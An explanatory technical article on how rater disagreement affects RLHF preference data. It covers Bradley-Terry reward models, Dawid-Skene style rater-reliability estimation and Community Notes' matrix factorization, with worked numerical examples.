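# Separating rater viewpoint from response quality in human preference data

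## Preference data, reward models and why raters disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows people, called raters, two responses to the same prompt and asks them to pick the better one. The records of these picks are called preference data. Training on many thousands of them moves the model towards the kinds of responses raters chose.

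Raters often disagree, and the usual training method doesn't account for which rater chose which response. Community Notes has a more severe version of this problem. Users of X write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note about a politician can gain or lose votes for reasons that have little to do with the note. The system's designers estimate how much of each rating comes from the rater's viewpoint and score the note on the rest. Doing the same with preference data might improve the training of language models, or it might discard information the models need.

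### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which gives any response a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher numbers. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, when the language model produces far more text than people could read.

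Raters usually record how strongly they prefer one response, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight-point scales, which rule out ties, but still reduced the answers to a binary choice before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be good. The rater only preferred it to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

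*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date. The rater preferred the second answer.

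To get from such picks to numbers, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If response *i* has score $r_i$ and response *j* has score $r_j$, the probability that a rater prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and the scores have no natural zero.

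Fitting the reward model then means finding the scoring function $r$ that makes the observed picks as probable as possible. With $n$ judgments, where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_{w,i}$ the response the rater chose and $y_{l,i}$ the one the rater rejected, the fit is

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{r} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

This is the pooled likelihood, and a reward model fitted this way is a pooled model. The index $i$ counts judgments, and the formula has no symbol for the rater. This amounts to assuming, as Liu and colleagues put it, that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

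A pooled reward model cannot distinguish a slight preference shared by all raters from a firm disagreement between them. Suppose 100 people compare a long answer with a short one and 60 pick the long one. The best-fitting gap between the two reward scores is log(60/40), about 0.41, which reproduces the 60%. The gap would be the same whether all 100 people were close to indifferent and leaned slightly towards the long answer, or 60 firmly wanted length and 40 firmly wanted brevity. In both cases, training pushes the language model towards length. With a different group of raters, 60 of whom preferred brevity, training would push it towards brevity, even though the two answers were the same.

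Many developers simplify the data further before fitting a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe taking the majority vote as standard practice when several people judge the same pair. Majority voting discards the votes of the 40 dissenters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, similarly object that a 3-to-2 vote counts the same in training as a 5-to-0 vote.

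### Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and in about 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They did not count cases where every rater had only a slight preference or none.

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers chatbot users who vote on responses in passing, have no incentive to give the correct label, and may choose at random. If attentive raters pick the better response 90% of the time, and 10% of all labels are random, the share of labels favoring the better response drops from 90% to 86%. Random labels shrink the gap between two responses, but with enough labels they do not reverse the order.

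Leniency is a rater's tendency to score high or low regardless of the item. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) give an example from film ratings in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical user named Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average, so a first estimate of Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. Psychologists who study testing have long modelled the same tendency as "severity". *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model to human and machine raters of summaries. The model subtracts each rater's severity as a separate term from the one for the summary's quality.

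Rater leniency has little effect on reward models trained on direct comparisons, because a lenient rater judges both responses more generously and the difference between them stays the same. Leniency does distort the data when raters score responses separately and a strict rater scores one response while a lenient rater scores the other.

Raters also disagree when the task is ambiguous. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. In one response, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it prints a database command line and waits for input. Raters who disagree about this pair may have the same tastes but read the request differently, and a clearer prompt would probably lead them to agree.

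Raters also disagree because their viewpoints differ in stable ways, and a clearer prompt would not help. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model in MultiPref wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying that it comes down to personal preference. A rater who likes thorough answers will pick the long one here and tend to pick long ones on later prompts. "Viewpoint" here includes taste and attitudes to refusal as well as politics. For example, another MultiPref prompt asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one model declined while the other complied enthusiastically.

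In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of rater disagreement in language research, Xu and Jurgens (2026) separate systematic variation from random variation because only systematic variation has structure that a model can learn. A single pick isn't enough to tell which kind it is. The rater who chose the 53-word answer may have clicked at random, may have read the question as a request for a quick tip, or may prefer short answers in general. Fifty picks by the same rater would make it much easier to tell, provided the dataset links them to that rater.

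Preference datasets that keep each annotator's labels are scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 was first released with only mean scores, and the individual scores followed later. The instructions given to raters also matter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, told its raters to follow their own opinion, whereas many projects give raters a rubric. A rater can misapply a rubric, but it is much harder to say what would count as a mistake when a rater is asked for an opinion. Even so, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels record no real preference at all.

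### Matrix factorization and bridging

If the dataset identifies its raters, matrix factorization can find their viewpoints without asking about them. In an invented table, four raters score four responses from 1 to 5. Ana and Ben like long answers, while Chloe and Dev like short ones. Ben is also strict, and Dev is lenient. A dash means the rater never saw the response.

| Rater | Long answer | Short answer | Clear answer | Muddled answer |
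|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Ben | 3 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Chloe | – | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Item intercept | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The short answer and the clear answer have the same average score, but only because of which raters happened to score each one. Ben never saw the short answer, which he would have given a 1, and Dev never saw the clear answer, which he would have given a 5.

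Every number in the table follows the rule that Koren and colleagues set out for films,

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i \cdot p_u .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, which is 3 once the four gaps are filled in. The item intercept $b_i$ is the part of the rating that depends only on the response, and $b_u$ is the rater's leniency (−1 for Ben, +1 for Dev, 0 for the others). The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the response's. The rater's factor is +1 for Ana and Ben and −1 for Chloe and Dev. The response's factor is +1 for the long answer, −1 for the short answer, and 0 for the other two. So Dev's 5 for the short answer is 3 + 0 + 1 + (−1)(−1).

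In practice, nobody knows these terms in advance, so the computer searches for the values that reproduce the known ratings with the smallest squared error and uses them to predict the missing ratings. Twelve ratings are far too few to determine so many values. Even with millions of ratings, most of the table is empty, so Koren and colleagues add a penalty on large values, which keeps the model from fitting the known ratings perfectly but predicting the missing ones badly.

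The viewpoint axis is whatever pattern best explains the variation in ratings that averages and rater leniency leave unexplained, so nobody chooses its meaning in advance. In Netflix data, the strongest axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious stories with strong female leads. With AI responses, it could be politics or response length.

A film service uses the viewpoint term to match films to customers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the earlier name of Community Notes), fit the same four terms but use only the note's intercept as its public score.

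Their method is an example of bridging. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) uses the word broadly, for anything that increases understanding and trust across divides. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes "diverse approval" as the most common way to put this into practice. In this narrower sense, the one that carries over to reward models, bridging scores an item by its support from raters who usually disagree with each other, instead of by its total support. Suppose one camp makes up 80% of a population and another makes up 20%. A statement approved by 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small camp has 74% support overall. A statement approved by 65% of each camp has less total support, but it is the one that bridges. Some systems sort people into camps and compare approval rates in this way. Matrix factorization instead places people along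 a continuous axis, so it needs no camps.

Broad approval is not the same as quality. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of puppy videos, which people on every side approve of but which do nothing to improve political debate.

### What it could mean to clean the data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines preference data cleaning as finding unreliable judgments and either removing or correcting them. It treats a dataset as a mixture, with a share $1-\alpha$ of high-quality judgments and a share $\alpha$ of low-quality ones, and cleaning should leave only the high-quality share. This definition assumes that one response in each pair is genuinely preferable. That seems fine for the question about the South African president, but it is hard to know what the genuinely preferable length would be for the necklace.

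A method that drops judgments would delete Chloe's 4 for the short answer. One that relabels would replace it with an estimate of the right score, and one that reweights would keep it but count it less. Huang and colleagues combine all three operations. They infer the most probable label for each comparison, trusting some raters more than others, discard the comparisons that come out as ties, and then give more weight to the ones where reliable raters agree.

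Another option is to leave Chloe's 4 unchanged and estimate a different target. Factorization splits her rating into 3 for the overall average, 0 for her leniency, 0 for the response and 1 for the match between a short answer and a reader who likes short answers. Only the 0 for the response, called the item intercept, goes into the score. This does not require treating her rating as a mistake. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty, and list as candidates an average over everyone, a separate score for each subgroup, a personal score for each rater and a robust aggregate. The item intercept is another candidate. Added to the overall average, it gives the rating the model predicts from a rater of average leniency at the zero point of the viewpoint axis, even if no such rater exists.

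Removing the viewpoint part of each judgment should make a score worse at predicting a particular rater's next choice, because that rater's viewpoint helps predict it. A fairer test of whether the removal improves the training signal is whether the score predicts choices well among raters whose viewpoints were rare in the training data, and whether people of different viewpoints prefer responses from a language model trained on that score to those from a model trained on pooled judgments.

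The pooled model may also be a stronger baseline than it appears. If all four raters had scored every response in the invented table, the plain averages for the short and clear answers would have been 3 and 4, the same ordering that the intercepts give, without any factorization. Separating viewpoint from quality helps only when the raters' viewpoints are unbalanced, or when people with different viewpoints judge different responses.

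## Crowdsourcing models that estimate how reliable each rater is

If some raters are careless, a developer can count their votes less, but first has to find out who they are. This is hard because developers use raters when they have no answer key to check the raters' work against.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Many later methods for combining the labels of paid online workers build on this method, and some researchers now apply it to preference data.

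### Estimating answers and error rates together

The method assumes that each item has one true but unobserved label, and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when each label is the true one. Huang and colleagues use three labels for a pair of responses: A is better, B is better, or a tie. A rater who avoids choosing between responses would have high numbers in the tie column, whichever label is true.

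Write $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ for the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the truth is $t$, and $\pi_t$ for how common the truth $t$ is overall. If the confusion matrices were known, the probability that comparison $i$ has truth $t$, given the labels $y_{ij}$, would follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}.$$

If the truths were known, each confusion matrix would be a matter of counting. In fact neither is known, so the computer starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. It counts each comparison fractionally, according to how probable each truth currently looks:

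$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}.$$

Both sums run over the comparisons that rater $j$ judged, so raters can skip items. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization (EM). Dawid and Skene describe it in their abstract as "slow but sure".

An invented example with three raters, four comparisons and no ties is small enough to work by hand. Its starting guess is the share of votes, as in *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010).

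| Comparison | Eli | Fay | Gus | Starting probability that A is better | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0 | 0.02 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so we expect A to be better in two of the four comparisons. Eli chose A in comparisons 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 1.67, so his estimated accuracy when A is better is 1.67/2, or 0.83. Fay voted as Eli did and also gets 0.83. Gus chose A in comparisons 1 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 1.33, so he gets 0.67. In this example, each rater has the same estimated accuracy when B is better.

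We can now estimate the truths again. In comparison 2, Eli and Fay chose A and Gus chose B. If A is better, the probability of those votes is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, or about 0.231. If B is better, it is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, or about 0.019. The overall shares of A and B are equal, so the probability that A is better is 0.231/(0.231 + 0.019), or about 0.93, up from 0.67 before the round.

A second round raises the estimated accuracy of Eli and Fay to 0.95 and lowers Gus's to 0.53. With more rounds, the estimates for Eli and Fay approach 1 and the estimate for Gus approaches 0.5, which gives his votes no more weight than coin tosses.

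Raykar and colleagues show that, with two possible labels, combining the raters' labels amounts to a weighted vote. A rater who is right with probability $a$, whichever response is better, gets a weight proportional to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. For example, if one rater who is right 95% of the time picks A and two who are right 60% of the time pick B, the probability that A is better is about 89%.

Each round never makes the observed votes less probable, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally the best. In the example, a second solution fits equally well, in which Eli and Fay are always wrong and every truth is reversed. The votes alone aren't enough to determine which solution is correct, but starting from the majority vote makes the procedure more likely to reach the one in which most raters are mostly right. "Reliable" in these models therefore means something like "in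 agreement with the other raters, especially those who agree with each other".

This makes sense if raters who agree usually do so because they are right. The formulas rely on a stronger assumption, that raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true in general. For example, almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their labels are correlated.

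### Difficulty, features and schools of thought

A confusion matrix belongs to a rater, so the basic method expects the same error rate on an obvious item as on an ambiguous one. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add item difficulty in a model called GLAD. The probability that rater $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_j \beta_i),$$

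where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's skill, $\beta_i$ is positive and larger for easier items, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. On a very hard item even an excellent rater is close to 50%. A negative $\alpha_j$ describes a rater who tends to give the wrong answer, and the calculation then counts that rater's votes in reverse.

In a simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. In a test with real raters, 20 online workers sorted photographs of smiles into enjoyment smiles and social smiles. GLAD matched expert labels on 78% of the 160 photographs, and majority voting matched them on 72%.

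Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the gap between two reward scores by a number for the rater's commitment. When this number is 1, the rater follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and when it is 0, the rater picks at random. The formula is the same as GLAD's, with the score gap in place of ease, so a pair is hard when its two responses are about equally good.

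Raykar and colleagues add a classifier, which they train on the items' features while estimating the raters' accuracies. The classifier gives each item its own starting probability, replacing the single overall rate $\pi_t$, and is then retrained on the improved labels. For preference data, the classifier could be the reward model. If the features are the differences between two responses, their logistic classifier is a Bradley-Terry model with a linear score.

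Their largest gains come from simulated raters. On breast scans with biopsy results, they simulated one expert radiologist and seven novices. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random cancer above a random benign case. Their estimated labels scored 0.967, compared with 0.872 for majority voting. However, the simulated radiologists made errors exactly as the model assumes, which favors the method. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions, the estimated labels scored 0.944, compared with 0.937 for majority voting. The classifier improved more, from 0.828 to 0.879.

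Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, come closest to a viewpoint factor. They give each image a list of numbers $x_i$, standing for features such as color or beak shape, and each rater a list of weights $w_j$ on those features. Each rater also has a threshold $t_j$ for answering yes. The probability of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(w_j \cdot x_i - t_j),$$

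where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The product $w_j \cdot x_i$ has the same form as the viewpoint term in matrix factorization, and the threshold resembles leniency with the sign reversed. The computer infers all of these numbers from the yes and no answers alone.

To check that the weights are meaningful, Welinder and colleagues showed online workers pictures of two types of artificial creatures. They told some workers that height distinguished the types and told others that color did. The fitted weights fell into two clusters that matched the two sets of instructions. In a second experiment, 40 workers viewed each of 240 photographs and said whether they could see a duck. The workers fell into at least three groups: some counted only ducks, some counted ducks and grebes, and some counted ducks, grebes, and geese. Welinder and colleagues call such groups "schools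 of thought".

Welinder and colleagues' model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD, which models rater skill. In their simulations, GLAD also did worse than majority voting when raters' thresholds varied widely. GLAD gives each rater a single skill number, which can't describe raters who are competent but apply different criteria.

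Still, every photograph has a correct answer (a grebe, for example, is not a duck), and the model uses the schools of thought to recover it. The model has no separate term, like the item intercept, to capture what all the schools recognise in an image.

### Reliability estimates for preference pairs

Huang and colleagues apply Dawid and Skene's method to the helpfulness judgments in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters. They measure each rater's reliability by averaging the three "correct" entries in the rater's confusion matrix. Random answers would score about 0.33. In MultiPref the mean was 0.646, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8. A few fell below 0.4, mainly because they had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

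Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses the inferred labels to train a language model on chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Pairs where reliable raters agree get somewhat more weight. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3-to-1 split gets 0.59.

They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates adjusted for answer length. All are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref.

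| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident judgments removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability-based labels and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The gains are modest and come mostly from the new labels. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. Huang and colleagues also tried down-weighting contested pairs more strongly by using the raw agreement score as the weight, which would give the 3-to-1 pair only 0.19, but the AlpacaEval result fell back to 35.5%.

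It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which raters are reliable. The method drops 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, whereas equal voting drops 12%. Some of the improvement may come from removing close calls, which a filter could do without rater identities. The comparison with removing low-confidence judgments only partly addresses this possibility, because raters can be confident and still disagree.

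The HelpSteer2 results strengthen the doubt. That dataset has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the record in place of a rater's identity, as if one person had made all the first judgments. They report that scores differ systematically across the six positions, but they don't claim to have recovered the real raters. Even so, the AlpacaEval result with DPO rose from 28.8% with equal votes to 31.8%, a gain about as large as with real identities. The same model scored 30.3% with no preference training, so training on equal votes had made it slightly worse.

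Both benchmarks compare each model's answers with those of a single older model, so neither measures whether the outvoted raters liked the new model more or less. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that removing or relabelling some contested pairs can improve a model's benchmark scores.

### Correcting each rater's scale

Unstable estimates for occasional raters are an old problem in crowdsourcing. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested six models on four datasets. In one dataset, from an online game, the median player had labelled only 13 items. A confusion matrix for the four possible labels has twelve free parameters, so 13 labels are hardly enough to estimate it. Paun and colleagues found that models with separate terms for each rater generally did better than models without them, but could overfit. One remedy is partial pooling,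 which pulls each rater's estimates towards the group's average, more strongly for raters with less data.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling to the scores that people give AI responses. The method doesn't estimate who is right. It starts from a finished pooled reward model and fits a straight line that converts its reward $r_{ji}$ for response $i$ into the score $s_{ji}$ that rater $j$ would give:

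$$s_{ji} \approx m_j\, r_{ji} + b_j.$$

The offset $b_j$ is the rater's leniency. The slope $m_j$ is larger for a rater who spreads scores widely and smaller for one who bunches them together. PEBS then replaces each rater's own estimate with a blend of that estimate and the group's. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much raters really differ and $V_j$ how uncertain this rater's estimate is. Suppose a rater's first few scores suggest an offset 20 points above the group's. If $\tau^2$ is 100 and $V_j$ is 300, the weight is 0.25 and PEBS uses an offset of 5 points. Once more scores have reduced $V_j$ to 25, the same estimate would get a weight of 0.8 and count for 16 points.

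Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, who scored responses from 0 to 100. A single line for all raters predicted held-out scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and the blended lines reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the single line. Most of that improvement comes from correcting for leniency, since adjusting each rater's offset alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Raters needed about five scores before the blend beat the single line. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that blending removes most of what distinguishes raters who have few scores and use the scale unusually, and recommends checking whether it harms minority raters.

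However, PEBS can't change which response wins, because it adjusts scores along a straight line with a positive slope, which keeps them in the order the pooled model gave them. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both before and after the correction. On MultiPref, where raters compare responses, the error fell by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula predicted 18%. Raj attributes the gap to a statistical assumption that does not suit ranked judgments. Leniency also largely cancels in a direct comparison, which would leave less to correct.

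The correction could still matter in training, because some methods use the size of a reward as well as the order. In a small reinforcement-learning test on PRISM, Raj found that training on the uncorrected reward collapsed as the language model moved away from its starting point, while training on the corrected reward did not. Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel pairs and trained new models on them, which raised accuracy on the choices of unseen raters by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain is hard to attribute to the rater correction, because the uncorrected rewards would normally pick the same winner between two responses that the same rater judged. It may come from relabelling with a reward model, whether or not the rewards are corrected.

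### When the majority shares a viewpoint

In PEBS, the pooled model determines each rater's ranking of responses. Methods descended from Dawid and Skene go further and label some raters as wrong. Xu and Jurgens point out that these methods assume each item has a single hidden label, so they attribute disagreement to unreliable raters. That assumption is reasonable when raters are identifying tumours or ducks. But the choice between the gold and silver necklace is a matter of taste, and these methods would still treat one answer as correct and the raters who chose the other as mistaken.

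The example with Eli, Fay and Gus shows how the model can rate people who share a bias above someone who is always correct. Suppose A is the longer response in comparisons 1 and 2, and B is longer in comparisons 3 and 4, so Eli and Fay chose the longer response every time. Suppose also that A is factually correct in comparisons 1 and 3, and B in comparisons 2 and 4, so Gus chose the correct response every time. The votes are unchanged, so the results are too. Eli and Fay's estimated accuracy approaches 100%, Gus's falls to 50%, and the inferred "true" label is whichever response is longer.

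In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that, in political ratings, a partisan whose ratings are predictable looks reliable in any model that equates consistency with quality. In Dawid and Skene's model, GLAD, and Raykar and colleagues' model, a reliable rater is one who agrees with the consensus, which a partisan can do without paying attention to quality. A shared viewpoint also breaks the assumption that raters make independent mistakes, so two partisans on the same side count as two confirmations when they are closer to one.

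A consistent rater with minority preferences can get a lower reliability estimate than a careless one. If most raters like long answers and Chloe likes short ones, she may agree with the model's inferred labels only 30% of the time. Her vote for a short answer then more than doubles the estimated odds that the long answer is better. This reversal is useful when a rater has misread the instructions and swapped the two labels, but Chloe reported her real preference.

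Real preference data are probably less extreme. Many pairs differ in ways that majority and minority raters both recognise, such as an obvious factual error, and a minority rater who judges those pairs correctly will get a mediocre reliability score rather than a very low one. Huang and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this, since the few very low scores in MultiPref belonged mostly to raters with little data. But a mediocre score still reduces a rater's influence, and everyone who shares the minority viewpoint would be affected.

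Huang and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They write that their latent true preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and treat it as a statistical device for combining conflicting judgments into one coherent signal. This is a fair reply to the objection that they assume one necklace is objectively correct. Someone has to turn conflicting votes into a training label, and a majority vote doesn't require an objective answer either.

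The reply doesn't change the weights, though. If the hidden label is only a summary of opinion, there is no obvious reason to call a rater unreliable for being far from it. Equal voting gives each person the same influence, while reliability weighting gives more to people who agree with the group, so a 60% majority can end up with much more than 60% of the total weight. That is easier to defend when most disagreement comes from carelessness than when the dissenters would give the same answer again. Carelessness is common. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

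One way to tell these cases apart is to test raters on questions whose answers are hardly in doubt. Liu, Cai and colleagues call these golden questions and recommend making them look like ordinary ones so that raters can't spot them. In experiments with paid online raters, golden questions revealed the raters' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which are instructions to give a particular answer. A careful rater with unusual tastes should pass, because taste matters little when one response is clearly better. But passing shows only that the rater was paying attention, so a developer would still have to decide what to do when attentive raters disagree.

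Other researchers no longer assume that each item has a single true label. Xu and Jurgens describe later models that predict each rater's own answer, using either a separate predictor for every rater or a learned list of numbers that describes the rater. NUTMEG is closer to Dawid and Skene's model. It estimates a true label and the raters' competence separately for each demographic group. This protects a minority viewpoint only if the raters who hold it share a recorded trait, and a preference for short answers may not correlate with age or gender. Goyal and colleagues infer viewpoints from the ratings and judge a rater's reliability only on what remains after removing the viewpoint's effect.

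## Community Notes: separating viewpoint from helpfulness

Community Notes started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". One side of a political argument could meet that threshold alone if it supplied most of the raters. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked on the project at Twitter, wanted notes that people with different politics would find helpful. They had no record of the raters' politics, so the researchers had to infer viewpoints from the ratings.

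### The model and its penalties

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Twitter later added "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5. The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the global mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $i_n$ is the note's intercept. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ are each a single number.

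These are the four terms that Koren and colleagues fit to film ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) recounts that the method became famous through the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict customers' film ratings. Jay Baxter, who first led the machine-learning work on Birdwatch, had previously worked on recommender systems, according to *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues. Unlike a recommender, Community Notes scores each note on $i_n$ alone.

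To fit the model, the computer looks for the values that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,n)} (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + \lambda_i \Big(\mu^2 + \sum_u i_u^2 + \sum_n i_n^2\Big) + \lambda_f \Big(\sum_u f_u^2 + \sum_n f_n^2\Big),$$

with $\lambda_i = 0.15$ and $\lambda_f = 0.03$. The first sum runs over the ratings people actually gave. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model explains a pattern by viewpoint where it can and uses the intercept for what remains.

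Suppose five raters with a viewpoint factor of +1 and no unusual leniency all call a note helpful, nobody else has rated it, and the global mean is zero. Any intercept and note factor that add up to 1 reproduce these ratings exactly. Under the published penalties, the pair with the smallest total penalty is an intercept of 0.17 and a factor of 0.83. With equal penalties, both would be 0.5. Wojcik and colleagues label a note helpful, and show it to the public, when its intercept is at least 0.40, so this one-sided note fails but would have passed with equal penalties. If five raters at −1 also call it helpful, the note factor can't fit both groups' ratings, and the intercept has to rise.

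A note with an intercept of −0.08 or less gets the label "not helpful", and a note with an intercept between −0.08 and the threshold for "helpful" gets "needs more ratings". The designers set the intercept penalty high because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

### Two notes with the same average

An example with six raters shows how the intercept can separate two notes that an average can't. The example leaves out leniency, the global mean and the penalties, and assumes we already know the raters' factors, which are +1 for four raters and −1 for the other two.

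| Note | Helpful ratings from the four at +1 | Helpful ratings from the two at −1 | Average | Intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The best fit reproduces each camp's average rating. For note A, the intercept plus the factor must equal 1, and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0, so both are 0.5. For note B, the sum must be 0.5 and the difference 1, so the intercept is 0.75 and the factor is −0.25.

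The intercept here is the average of the two camps' approval rates, so the camp of two counts as much as the camp of four. Note B scores higher because half of the larger camp and all of the smaller one approved of it.

The fit also handles missing ratings. If one of the two raters at −1 never sees note A, the note's average rises from 0.67 to 0.80, although nobody's opinion has changed. Its intercept stays at 0.5 because the remaining rater at −1 is enough to show how raters with that viewpoint judge the note.

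### Where zero lies on the viewpoint axis

The scores of 0.50 and 0.75 depend on putting zero halfway between the two camps, and the ratings can't tell us whether it belongs there. Add any number $c$ to every rater's factor, and subtract $c f_n$ from every note's intercept. The prediction becomes

$$(i_n - c f_n) + (f_u + c) f_n = i_n + f_u f_n,$$

which is exactly what it was before. Every choice of $c$ fits the ratings equally well, but the notes' scores change.

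| Where zero lies on the original axis | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| At the larger camp (+1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| At the raters' mean (+0.33) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Halfway between the camps (0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| At the smaller camp (−1) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A note's intercept is the rating the model predicts from a rater whose viewpoint is at zero, so moving zero changes which viewpoint the prediction is for. If we put zero at the raters' mean viewpoint, both intercepts return to 0.67, the average rating. The intercept equals the average for any note that all six raters have rated, because a least-squares line passes through the average of its points. Note B's whole advantage over note A therefore came from where we put zero.

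The correction for missing ratings still works when zero is moved to the raters' mean. If one rater at −1 skips note A, the note's average is again 0.80, but its intercept is still 0.67. Factorization can therefore make up for absent raters wherever zero lies. The position of zero determines how much each camp's opinion counts. Each camp has half the weight when zero is at the midpoint, while each rater has a sixth when it is at the raters' mean.

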